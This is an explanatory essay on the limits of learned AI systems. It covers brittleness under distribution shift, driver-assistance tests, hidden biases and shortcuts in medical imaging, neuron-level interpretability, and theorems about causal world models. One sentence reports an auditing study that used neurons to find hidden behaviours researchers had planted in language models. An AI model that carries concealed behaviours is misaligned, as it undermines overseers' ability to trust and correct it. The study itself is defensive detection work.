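CLIP's results were the best early evidence that training on broad data reduces brittleness. However, its 400 million training images came from the internet and included many sketches, so sketches may not have tested CLIP on unfamiliar input the way they test a network trained only on photographs.

In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the size of its training set, its use of captions and its training method. The variety of the training pictures explained most of the gain, and the other four causes contributed little or nothing. The tests did not settle whether CLIP had learned something general from that variety or had already seen pictures close to those in the tests.

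*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examined whether CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures well because its training data contains near-copies of them. For each test, the researchers measured how close the most similar ImageNet training pictures came. They then removed every picture closer than that from the type of data used to train CLIP, and trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and still did far better under shift than ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy, so near-copies could not explain the gain.

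A follow-up by the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles from the training data. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs, without drawings, paintings or other renditions, lost much of their advantage on those styles. Together, the two results show that a model does not need to have seen drawings that closely resemble the test drawings, but that having seen some drawings helps greatly.

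This suggests that pictures of snow from other cities can help a driving system handle snow on a new street, which weakens Cummings's claim that every condition in every place needs its own data collection. In the worked example, broad data mostly reduce the share of unfamiliar cases by making more kinds of condition familiar. But the experiments provide much weaker evidence that broad data improve accuracy on kinds of condition missing from the data.

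### Small details

Vision-language models can describe a complicated scene and still misread a simple part of it. In 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four leading models on tasks that are trivial for people: judging whether two circles overlapped, counting how many times two lines crossed, and identifying which letter of a word was circled. The models' average accuracy was below 60%.

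The pictures were clean and well lit, so the errors did not come from poor sensors. The errors matter because many safety checks depend on similar details, such as whether a needle has passed a red mark or two cables are touching. The models in that study are now several generations old, and some newer ones can crop and enlarge part of a picture while they reason. This helps with small details but takes time, so it may be practical for inspections but too slow for driving.

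### When the sensor loses the information

A thin layer of snow changes how a road looks, but the camera still records enough for a better-trained network to find the lane. Low sun shining straight into the lens, however, can turn part of the picture white. Training cannot recover a pedestrian from those white pixels, although earlier frames may show where the person was walking.

Suppose a pedestrian is present in 10% of the cases where a car's camera returns a completely white image. The most accurate rule is to always answer "no pedestrian", which is right 90% of the time but misses every pedestrian. A safe car has to slow down or use another sensor instead.

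Lidar emits its own light pulses, so it works in the dark and usually copes better with glare than a camera does. But fog droplets and snowflakes scatter the pulses, which shortens lidar's range and creates false points. Radar uses much longer waves that pass through fog and most snow, and it measures speed directly. Its picture is coarse, though, so a stopped car can be hard to tell from a bridge or a road sign. To avoid needless braking, designers may make the software discount stationary objects.

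Lidar and radar cannot detect a child through a parked van. If the child's legs are visible under the van, a camera may provide the only clue, and the software must infer from the legs that a child is there. Lidar and radar also do not remove brittleness in recognition. They can detect a solid object ahead, but predicting whether it will step into the road usually requires knowing what it is.

Cars on sale can still fail to respond to large objects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, did not stop for stationary vehicles. The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, the US road-safety regulator found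 that BlueCruise may struggle to detect stationary vehicles at freeway speeds, especially in poor light or low visibility. A stopped car on a freeway is uncommon but not a new kind of object, so the sensors and the rules for using them matter here as much as the range of the training data.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

Automatic emergency braking has a longer public record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied more than 1,500 real crashes. It found that cars with pedestrian braking were just as likely as cars without it to hit a pedestrian at night on unlit roads (Streetsblog, 2022). About a third of American pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened in those conditions.

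Later cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by AAA, the American motoring association, compares night-time tests of cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years with similar tests from 2019. In the recent tests, each car approached at 25 miles per hour on a closed course while an adult dummy crossed its path at a right angle. The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019, though the recent results varied between models.

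The rise from 0% to 60% in six years is strong evidence that perception in the dark can improve, although better cameras and headlights may explain some of the gain. The cars still hit the dummy in 40% of runs, at a modest speed and in a scenario that every manufacturer knows about.

AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear to help drivers see them. By day this did no harm and sometimes helped. At night the effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. One possible reason for the lost detection is that reflective strips shine so brightly in the headlights that they break up the outline of the body. A network trained mainly on people in ordinary clothes might then fail to recognise the shape.

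### Tests of hands-free driving

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) ran track tests for *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* and found that the cars' computer vision was extremely variable. In September 2026, Cummings told Physics Today about newer tests in which several recent car models drove towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour with nobody's hands on the wheel. After a couple of hundred runs, her team concluded that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

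This test is much harder than AAA's because the car is moving faster. With the same reaction time and braking as in the previous section's fog example, a car needs 18 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and 41 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour. At the higher speed, it therefore has to recognise the dummy from more than twice as far away, where the dummy fills a much smaller part of the image.

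Cummings did not name the system in the interview or say how often it failed, so the result does not show how the system compares with a human driver. The failure also involved only one system. If the other cars detected the dummy reliably, it would point to one manufacturer's design more than to a limit of machine learning.

A few hundred test runs can show that a system is unreliable but cannot prove that it is safe. If four cars each make 50 runs, one that hits the dummy in ten of them is plainly unreliable, but one that stops every time could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, by the 3/n rule in the previous section. If all 50 runs use the same dummy, road and weather, they also show little about whether the car would stop for a child in fog.

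Independent testers are beginning to vary the test cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes two tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. One test involved a vehicle turning left, and the other a pedestrian crossing where there was no crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child were carried on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The Tesla normally drove at 20 miles per hour on this track.

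The researchers attached only a precise satellite-positioning device to the Tesla. The device triggered the platforms so that the child could step out at a chosen distance, but it sent nothing to the car, which had to rely on its own sensors and software. Because the method requires no access to that software, outside testers can use it on cars already on sale and choose cases that the manufacturer has not practised.

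## Can hidden biases be found and removed?

In the tests with fog, odd poses and night-time braking, researchers knew which condition to change and could count the resulting errors. A hidden bias is harder to notice because errors on one group of patients may barely affect the overall score. Much of the research on hidden bias uses medical images because hospitals usually record patients' age and sex, and sometimes their race, so researchers can compare groups.

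### How a bias gets in

The simplest cause of hidden bias is a narrow sample. Few of the pipeline drone's photographs, for example, showed old, tar-coated pipe. Medical datasets can be just as narrow. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for COVID-19 scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on an outside dataset.

Labels can also reflect past medical practice rather than a patient's actual condition. Researchers often take labels for medical images from radiologists' reports. If doctors tended to miss a disease in young women, many who had it are labeled healthy, and a network trained on those labels learns to miss it too. Patient records also reflect the effects of treatment. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had received more intensive care and so died less often.

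Sometimes developers cannot measure what they want to predict, so they use a stand-in. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had lower costs than equally ill White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, so testing its cost predictions would not have revealed the bias.

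The last cause is a shortcut, a clue with no dependable link to the right answer. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A network can score well by detecting the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. In an emergency department, it may then miss the patients who most need help, because they haven't been treated yet and their X-rays show no tube.

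### A misleading score from two hospitals

Medical researchers usually report a score called AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model scores 1 and a model that guesses scores 0.5.

Suppose hospitals A and B each send 1,000 X-rays, of which 30% show pneumonia at A and 1% at B. A model uses only the hospital where each image was taken, and nothing about the lungs, so it ranks every patient from A as more likely to have pneumonia than every patient from B. The pooled data contain 310 sick patients and 1,690 healthy ones, which makes 523,900 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

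| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 297,000 | Right |
| Same hospital | Same hospital | 219,900 | Tie |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 7,000 | Wrong |

AUC = (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) ÷ 523,900 ≈ 0.78.

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. It cannot detect pneumonia, but its AUC on the pooled data could be mistaken for that of a moderately useful diagnostic tool.

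Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found nearly this situation in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

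A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 in Indiana, which had supplied no training data. Much of the pooled score came from the difference between the hospitals. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that the network was brittle, because it had never been that good at telling sick from healthy patients within one hospital.

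To check this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was in each hospital's images. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. A developer who looked only at pooled scores would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana. The rise is more certain than the fall, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

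X-rays contain many clues to the hospital that took them. A separate network identified which hospital had produced more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one manufacturer's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

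In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues found similar shortcuts in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers working in a hurry had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. The networks appeared accurate but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

External validation, which means testing a system on data from places that supplied none of its training data, exposes shortcuts of this kind but can miss those that exist everywhere. Hospitals worldwide treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so a network that looks for tubes may do well at all of them and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

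Even when a test contains no shortcuts, networks with similar scores can behave differently on other data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained networks repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary tests but differed on harder ones, such as eye photographs taken with a type of camera missing from the training data. They called this underspecification, because the data do not determine which of many equally accurate rules a network learns.

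### Testing each group separately

The most direct way to look for bias is to calculate error rates by group. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did this for networks that read chest X-rays, and found that women, Black patients and medically underserved patients were wrongly labelled healthy more often than other patients. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* notes that the effect was largest for people who belonged to more than one of these groups. Labelling a sick person healthy is the more dangerous error in screening because it can delay treatment.

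Networks may make biased diagnoses because they use race or sex as a shortcut. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. How they do so remains unexplained. This ability alone doesn't make a network biased, since the information may not affect its diagnosis.

Newer vision-language models learn from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without separate disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one called CheXzero on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero started from CLIP, the broadly trained model in the previous section, and then learned from X-rays taken in Boston. On 666 X-rays, it matched or beat three radiologists at detecting three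 conditions, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But the share of sick patients it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share the radiologists missed.

On the Spanish X-rays, the model's miss rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings. It differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of the 48. The model could also distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists with over ten years of experience did only slightly better than chance.

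The comparison with radiologists calls for some caution because it relied on three radiologists and 666 images, which include few patients from some groups. The paper's tiny p-values, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, appear to come from treating repeated resamplings of the same images as new data. Disease may also look different in young and old patients, so a gap between them can arise even if the model isn't using a shortcut. Still, gaps this large in a model with expert-level overall scores are a good reason to test each group separately.

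Testing by group gives imprecise results when the groups are small. If a test set includes 50 sick Black women and the model misses ten, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be from about 10% to 30%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many patients, and each further division by age or hospital leaves fewer in each group.

Testers also need to know which groups to compare. Hospitals record sex and age, but their datasets rarely include which patients with collapsed lungs had a chest tube. An important subgroup can go untested because nobody has labelled it, a problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called hidden stratification in 2020. Group testing also fails to find errors that occur in both the training and test labels. If inspectors missed leaks under tar in both sets of photographs, the drone's software can miss them too and still appear to work perfectly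 on old pipe.

### Changing one detail

Another method is the counterfactual edit, in which testers change one detail of a case, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. The usual difficulty in comparing real groups is that one group may be sicker, but that cannot explain a difference between two versions of the same case.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, took 286 published diagnostic puzzles and wrote eight versions of each patient's history, which differed only in the words for race and sex. They gave these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the images or a written description of them. They also varied the instructions and ran each trial three times, which produced 123,552 answers.

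The team found ten statistically significant differences between racial groups and four between the sexes, and concluded that the models were biased. But it made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant even if there were no bias, so chance alone would produce about 11 significant results for race and 4 for sex. The largest gap in accuracy between two racial groups, for the same model, sex and instructions, was 3.5 percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of bias in these models, although it can't rule out small effects.

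The test also could not show what a model does with racial information that it reads from the X-ray, because changing "Black" to "White" in the history does not change the image. Editing images convincingly is harder than editing text. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to redraw X-rays of healthy people as if they had COVID-19, and the reverse. The network changed markings near the edges as well as the lungs, which suggested that a model could use those markings as a shortcut. But an editing network can alter several things at once, and testers still have to recognise which changes have nothing to do with the disease.

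### Reading a network's internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. If inspectors could understand a network this way, they might find a shortcut before they had any images on which it fails.

Many researchers gave up on studying individual neurons, the obvious parts to study, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who worked on that early research, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

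A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact shares depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, by studying what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to two subjects that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

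A network with readable neurons can still be hard to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models needed to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about 20 times as many neurons for each piece of text. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A bias could likewise be spread across many small contributions that each look harmless.

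Suppose an inspector finds a neuron in an X-ray network that responds to the metal token. This shows that the network detects the token, but not that its diagnosis depends on it. The inspector can test for this dependence by switching the neuron off and running the same images again. If the scores change for patients with tokens, the diagnosis depended on the token, unless the neuron also carries medically relevant information.

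Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner and careless statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Inspectors therefore need to try the same method on an untrained network as a control, and should distrust an explanation if the untrained network yields a similar one.

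There is some evidence that reading neurons can reveal problems nobody has described to the inspector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models that had received extra training. But researchers had planted these behaviours, and the models did not diagnose patients. Finding an accidental bias in a medical network is harder, because the inspector must also recognise it as a bias. For example, an inspector could easily tell that a neuron detects portable scanners, but would see the danger only if they knew how hospitals use such scanners.

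### Corrections and new hospitals

To correct a bias they have found, developers can collect more examples from a neglected group, give errors on that group more weight in training, or train the model to predict a better target than cost. They can also train the model so that a second network cannot predict a patient's group from the model's internal representation.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such corrections last. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the patient characteristic, the training method and its settings. With ordinary training, the networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrections closed this gap in Boston with hardly any loss of overall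 accuracy.

The networks then read X-rays from other hospitals. Those with the highest overall accuracy in Boston tended to have the highest elsewhere, much as Miller and colleagues had found with photographs. But fairness did not carry over reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

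In one of the study's examples, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at the same rate. On images from Boston, the error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

The study also found that picking the networks whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than picking those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Developers can measure this information without any data from the new hospital.

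An earlier experiment also produced a correction that worked at other hospitals. Technicians often take X-rays from the front when patients are too ill to stand, so a network can use the direction of the beam as a clue to how sick someone is. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, report that a network trained to ignore this direction detected pneumonia better at outside hospitals than an ordinary network did. They had identified the shortcut and removed it, whereas closing a gap in error rates at one hospital may leave the cause of the gap in place.

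Correcting one measure of fairness can also worsen another. Suppose a disease affects 300 of 1,000 patients in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a model detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In the group with more disease, it raises 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 77% of its alarms are correct. In the other group, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% are correct. If developers adjust the model until its alarms are equally reliable in both groups, its error rates will differ between them. No imperfect model can meet both standards when a disease is more common in one group, so someone has to decide which standard matters more.

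### Is a machine's bias easier to correct than a person's?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the study of the cost algorithm, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. His argument is strong on measurement. Horiuchi and colleagues could show a model eight versions of the same patient, whereas a doctor would remember the case and guess the purpose of the test. Developers can also correct every copy of a model at once. Obermeyer and colleagues later built a corrected version of the algorithm they had criticised, and it was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

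But someone has to find the bias first, and the cost algorithm was already in wide use when outside researchers obtained the data to examine it. In 2024 Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of medical AI and relied on developers' own assessments. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* adds that there is no agreed numerical method for routinely checking models in use. Until someone finds the bias, one biased model can affect far more patients than one biased doctor, and doctors who rely on the model may adopt its errors.

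The argument also depends on a correction lasting. The results from Boston suggest that it often has to be rechecked at each new hospital, and D'Amour's work suggests rechecking it after each retraining. A large hospital can do that, but a small one may have too few patients from each group to get a clear answer. The test of CheXzero is also evidence against assuming that a machine starts out less biased than the people it assists.

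Removing information about a patient's group is not always right. Sex causally affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would make worse predictions. For many other diseases, race predicts illness only through things such as income and access to care, which vary between places and over time. A network trained on records learns a correlation in both cases, but the correlation alone does not show whether it reflects a cause or a shortcut.

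## Do learned systems have causal models?

The 2022 National Academies committee said that learned AI cannot tell causation from correlation because it relies on "simple pattern recognition". Since then, researchers have proved when a system must have a causal model, tested language models on causal questions, and looked for models of the world inside neural networks.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

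Judea Pearl, whose work the committee relied on, sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of each. "What does a symptom indicate about a disease?" is a question about seeing. "Will an aspirin cure my headache?" is about doing. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining what would have happened without the aspirin.

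The notation distinguishes the levels. P(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where someone observes x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to set x. In the pipeline company's records from the first section, P(leak|valve closed) is high because operators close valves after they find leaks. But closing a valve does not cause a leak, so P(leak|do(valve closed)) is no higher than usual. The software that advised leaving the valve open had used the first probability in place of the second.

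At the third level, P(yₓ|x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the notation, experiments can answer second-level questions, but third-level questions require knowledge of the mechanisms.

Pearl represents mechanisms with a structural causal model, which has a rule for computing each variable from its direct causes and from chance factors outside the model. To predict the effect of closing a valve, an engineer replaces the valve's rule with the fixed value "closed", leaves every other rule unchanged and recalculates.

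### The asthma patients

The best-known example of a model that failed to separate correlation from causation comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

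Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma all receive intensive care and 5% die, compared with 10% of other patients. On an ordinary ward, 20% of the asthma patients would die. A model trained on the records correctly reports that

P(death|asthma) = 5%,

and ranks these patients as low-risk. The hospital then saves money by sending them to an ordinary ward. For that decision it needed a different number:

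P(death|asthma, do(ordinary ward)) = 20%.

The hospital has 200 deaths instead of 50. The model's prediction was accurate until the hospital acted on it, and tests on held-back records from the same hospital would have confirmed that accuracy.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the real project. On one set of patients, their AUC (the ranking score explained in the previous section) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each patient characteristic a weight. The team still judged the networks too risky for a clinical trial because, although it knew how to correct the asthma error, it could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, they might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason.

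Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It represents how each characteristic affects risk as a separate graph, with a few more graphs for pairs of characteristics. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph, but this relies on the doctor's causal knowledge and doesn't give the model any.

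### What records alone cannot settle

More records would not have helped the asthma model. Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that information from one level almost never determines the answers at a higher level, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

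The proof of the step from seeing to doing starts with any causal model in which some variables depend on others. It then constructs a second model that produces exactly the same records, but in which one hidden factor drives everything. Suppose a pipeline runs at high pressure half the time, and leaks appear on 10% of high-pressure days and 2% of low-pressure days. In one world, pressure causes the extra leaks. In another, frost causes the leaks and also leads operators to raise the pressure. If the company keeps the pressure low every day, leaks fall to 2% of days in the first world but stay at the overall average of 6% in the second. The company's past records would look the same in both worlds, even if they covered a century. Setting the pressure by coin toss for a month could begin to show which world the company is in.

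Experimental results can also fail to answer questions at the third level. Suppose a trial confirms that 200 of every 1,000 asthma patients die on an ordinary ward and 50 of every 1,000 die in intensive care. A patient has died on the ward, and her family asks whether intensive care would have saved her. If the 50 who die in intensive care would also have died on the ward, intensive care would have saved 150 of the 200 who die there, so the probability that it would have saved her is 75%. If those 50 would have survived on the ward, intensive care would have saved all 200, and the probability is 100%. The trial is consistent with any probability from 75% to 100%, because nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments.

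In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) similarly showed that inference without assumptions can yield substantive causal conclusions only for a "meager" set of causal models, a mathematical term for a negligible set. Pearl (2018) had earlier listed seven tasks that, in his view, systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

People often take the theorem to mean that machine learning can never discover causes, but Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. It applies to data from a lower level with no further assumptions, and scientists usually have some. Suppose another hospital treated 125 asthma patients on an ordinary ward, mostly mild cases. Of 100 mild patients 4 died, and of 25 severe patients 9 died, which gives a death rate of 10.4%. If half of all asthma patients are severe, the hospital can reweight the two groups:

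P(death|do(ordinary ward)) = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 36% = 20%.

This answer comes from records alone, and it is right only if severity was the only thing that affected both where doctors sent patients and whether they survived. If doctors also looked at something that nobody wrote down, the calculation fails, and no one could tell from the records.

The theorem also does not limit systems that act. A robot that pushes a cup and watches it fall is running an experiment, and so is a model such as GPT-6 Astra when it tries moves in an unfamiliar puzzle to work out the rules. Language models mostly learn passively, but the text they learn from includes reports of experiments. A model trained on the results of thousands of drug trials has information about the effects of interventions, even though it ran none of the trials. Such information helps less with one company's pipeline, because nobody has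 published a trial on it.

### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof does not depend on how the agent works or how developers trained it.

The range of changes has to be very wide. It includes fixing any variable in the environment at any value, altering it by a set rule such as adding a constant, and random mixtures of such changes, such as adding noise. Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. They assume that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent could otherwise ignore its surroundings, and that the agent's decision does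 not affect the part of the world that determines the outcome. The second assumption holds for labelling a scan but not for steering a car. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that change the environment.

The theorem applies even if the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes it stronger, because an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

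The proof extracts causal knowledge from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to send a repair crew to a pipeline. A crew costs 1 unit, and an unrepaired leak costs 5. Testers want to find p, the probability of a leak when they set the pressure to high. They tell the agent that they will set it to high and that, with probability 1 − q, they will also make sure that the pipe does not leak. The chance of a leak is then qp, so a crew is worth sending if 5qp is more than 1. As the testers raise q, a perfect agent switches from "don't send" to "send" at

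q = 1/(5p).

If it switches at q = 0.4, then p = 0.5. When the testers repeat this with the pressure set to low, the agent switches at q = 0.8, so p = 0.25. They have learned from the agent's decisions alone that pressure affects leaks, and by how much. The full proof applies the same idea to every variable that affects the outcome, including those the agent cannot observe.

A slightly imperfect agent switches a little early or late, so the testers recover only approximate probabilities and may miss weak causes. When the regret is small, the error in these probabilities grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

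Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risk well from the start, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to judge risk equally well. The asthma model lacked this knowledge and failed as soon as the treatment changed.

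### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. It shows that an agent able to complete long sequences of sub-goals must have learned a world model, here a table of how likely each next state is for each state and action. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover this model. Having such a model is close to being able to simulate the effects of possible actions, which the 2022 committee said AI could not do.

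The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot turns a stiff valve and succeeds in 70% of attempts. A tester tells it to make 100 attempts and aim for either at most r successes or more than r. Its first action shows which option it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses the likelier option, so it switches when r reaches about 70, and the tester can infer that the probability of success is about 0.7.

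Real agents fail at times. Let P be the true probability, n the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 22 percentage points for sequences of 11 sub-goals, 7 points for 101 and 0.7 points for 10,001. An agent that can complete very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails.

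The formula is less reassuring about rare events, which is where many accidents begin. If P is 1 in 1,000 and the agent handles 101 sub-goals, the error can be almost five times as large as P. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still perform as well as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues point out that agents of limited skill need to learn only the more common transitions.

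They also proved that even a perfect agent needs no world model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a network that labels one X-ray at a time has a world model.

The remaining assumptions fit a puzzle better than they fit driving. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must see all of it, whereas a driver cannot see behind a parked van. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes environments where irreversible harm, such as a death, is possible. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the performance requirement may be stricter than necessary.

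An agent can also know the effects of its actions without knowing all the causes. If two things always change in the same step, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. It can then pursue new goals in the same environment, but may fail if someone changes the environment by altering one of them directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than handling new goals.

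### What each side can take from the theorems

People who expect the limits to last can argue from the 2024 theorem that a system without a good causal model is brittle, because it must do badly after at least some changes. The hierarchy theorem also shows that passive records usually cannot supply the missing model. Richens and Everitt warn that training for reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn a causal model, because it cannot learn one that its training data do not determine.

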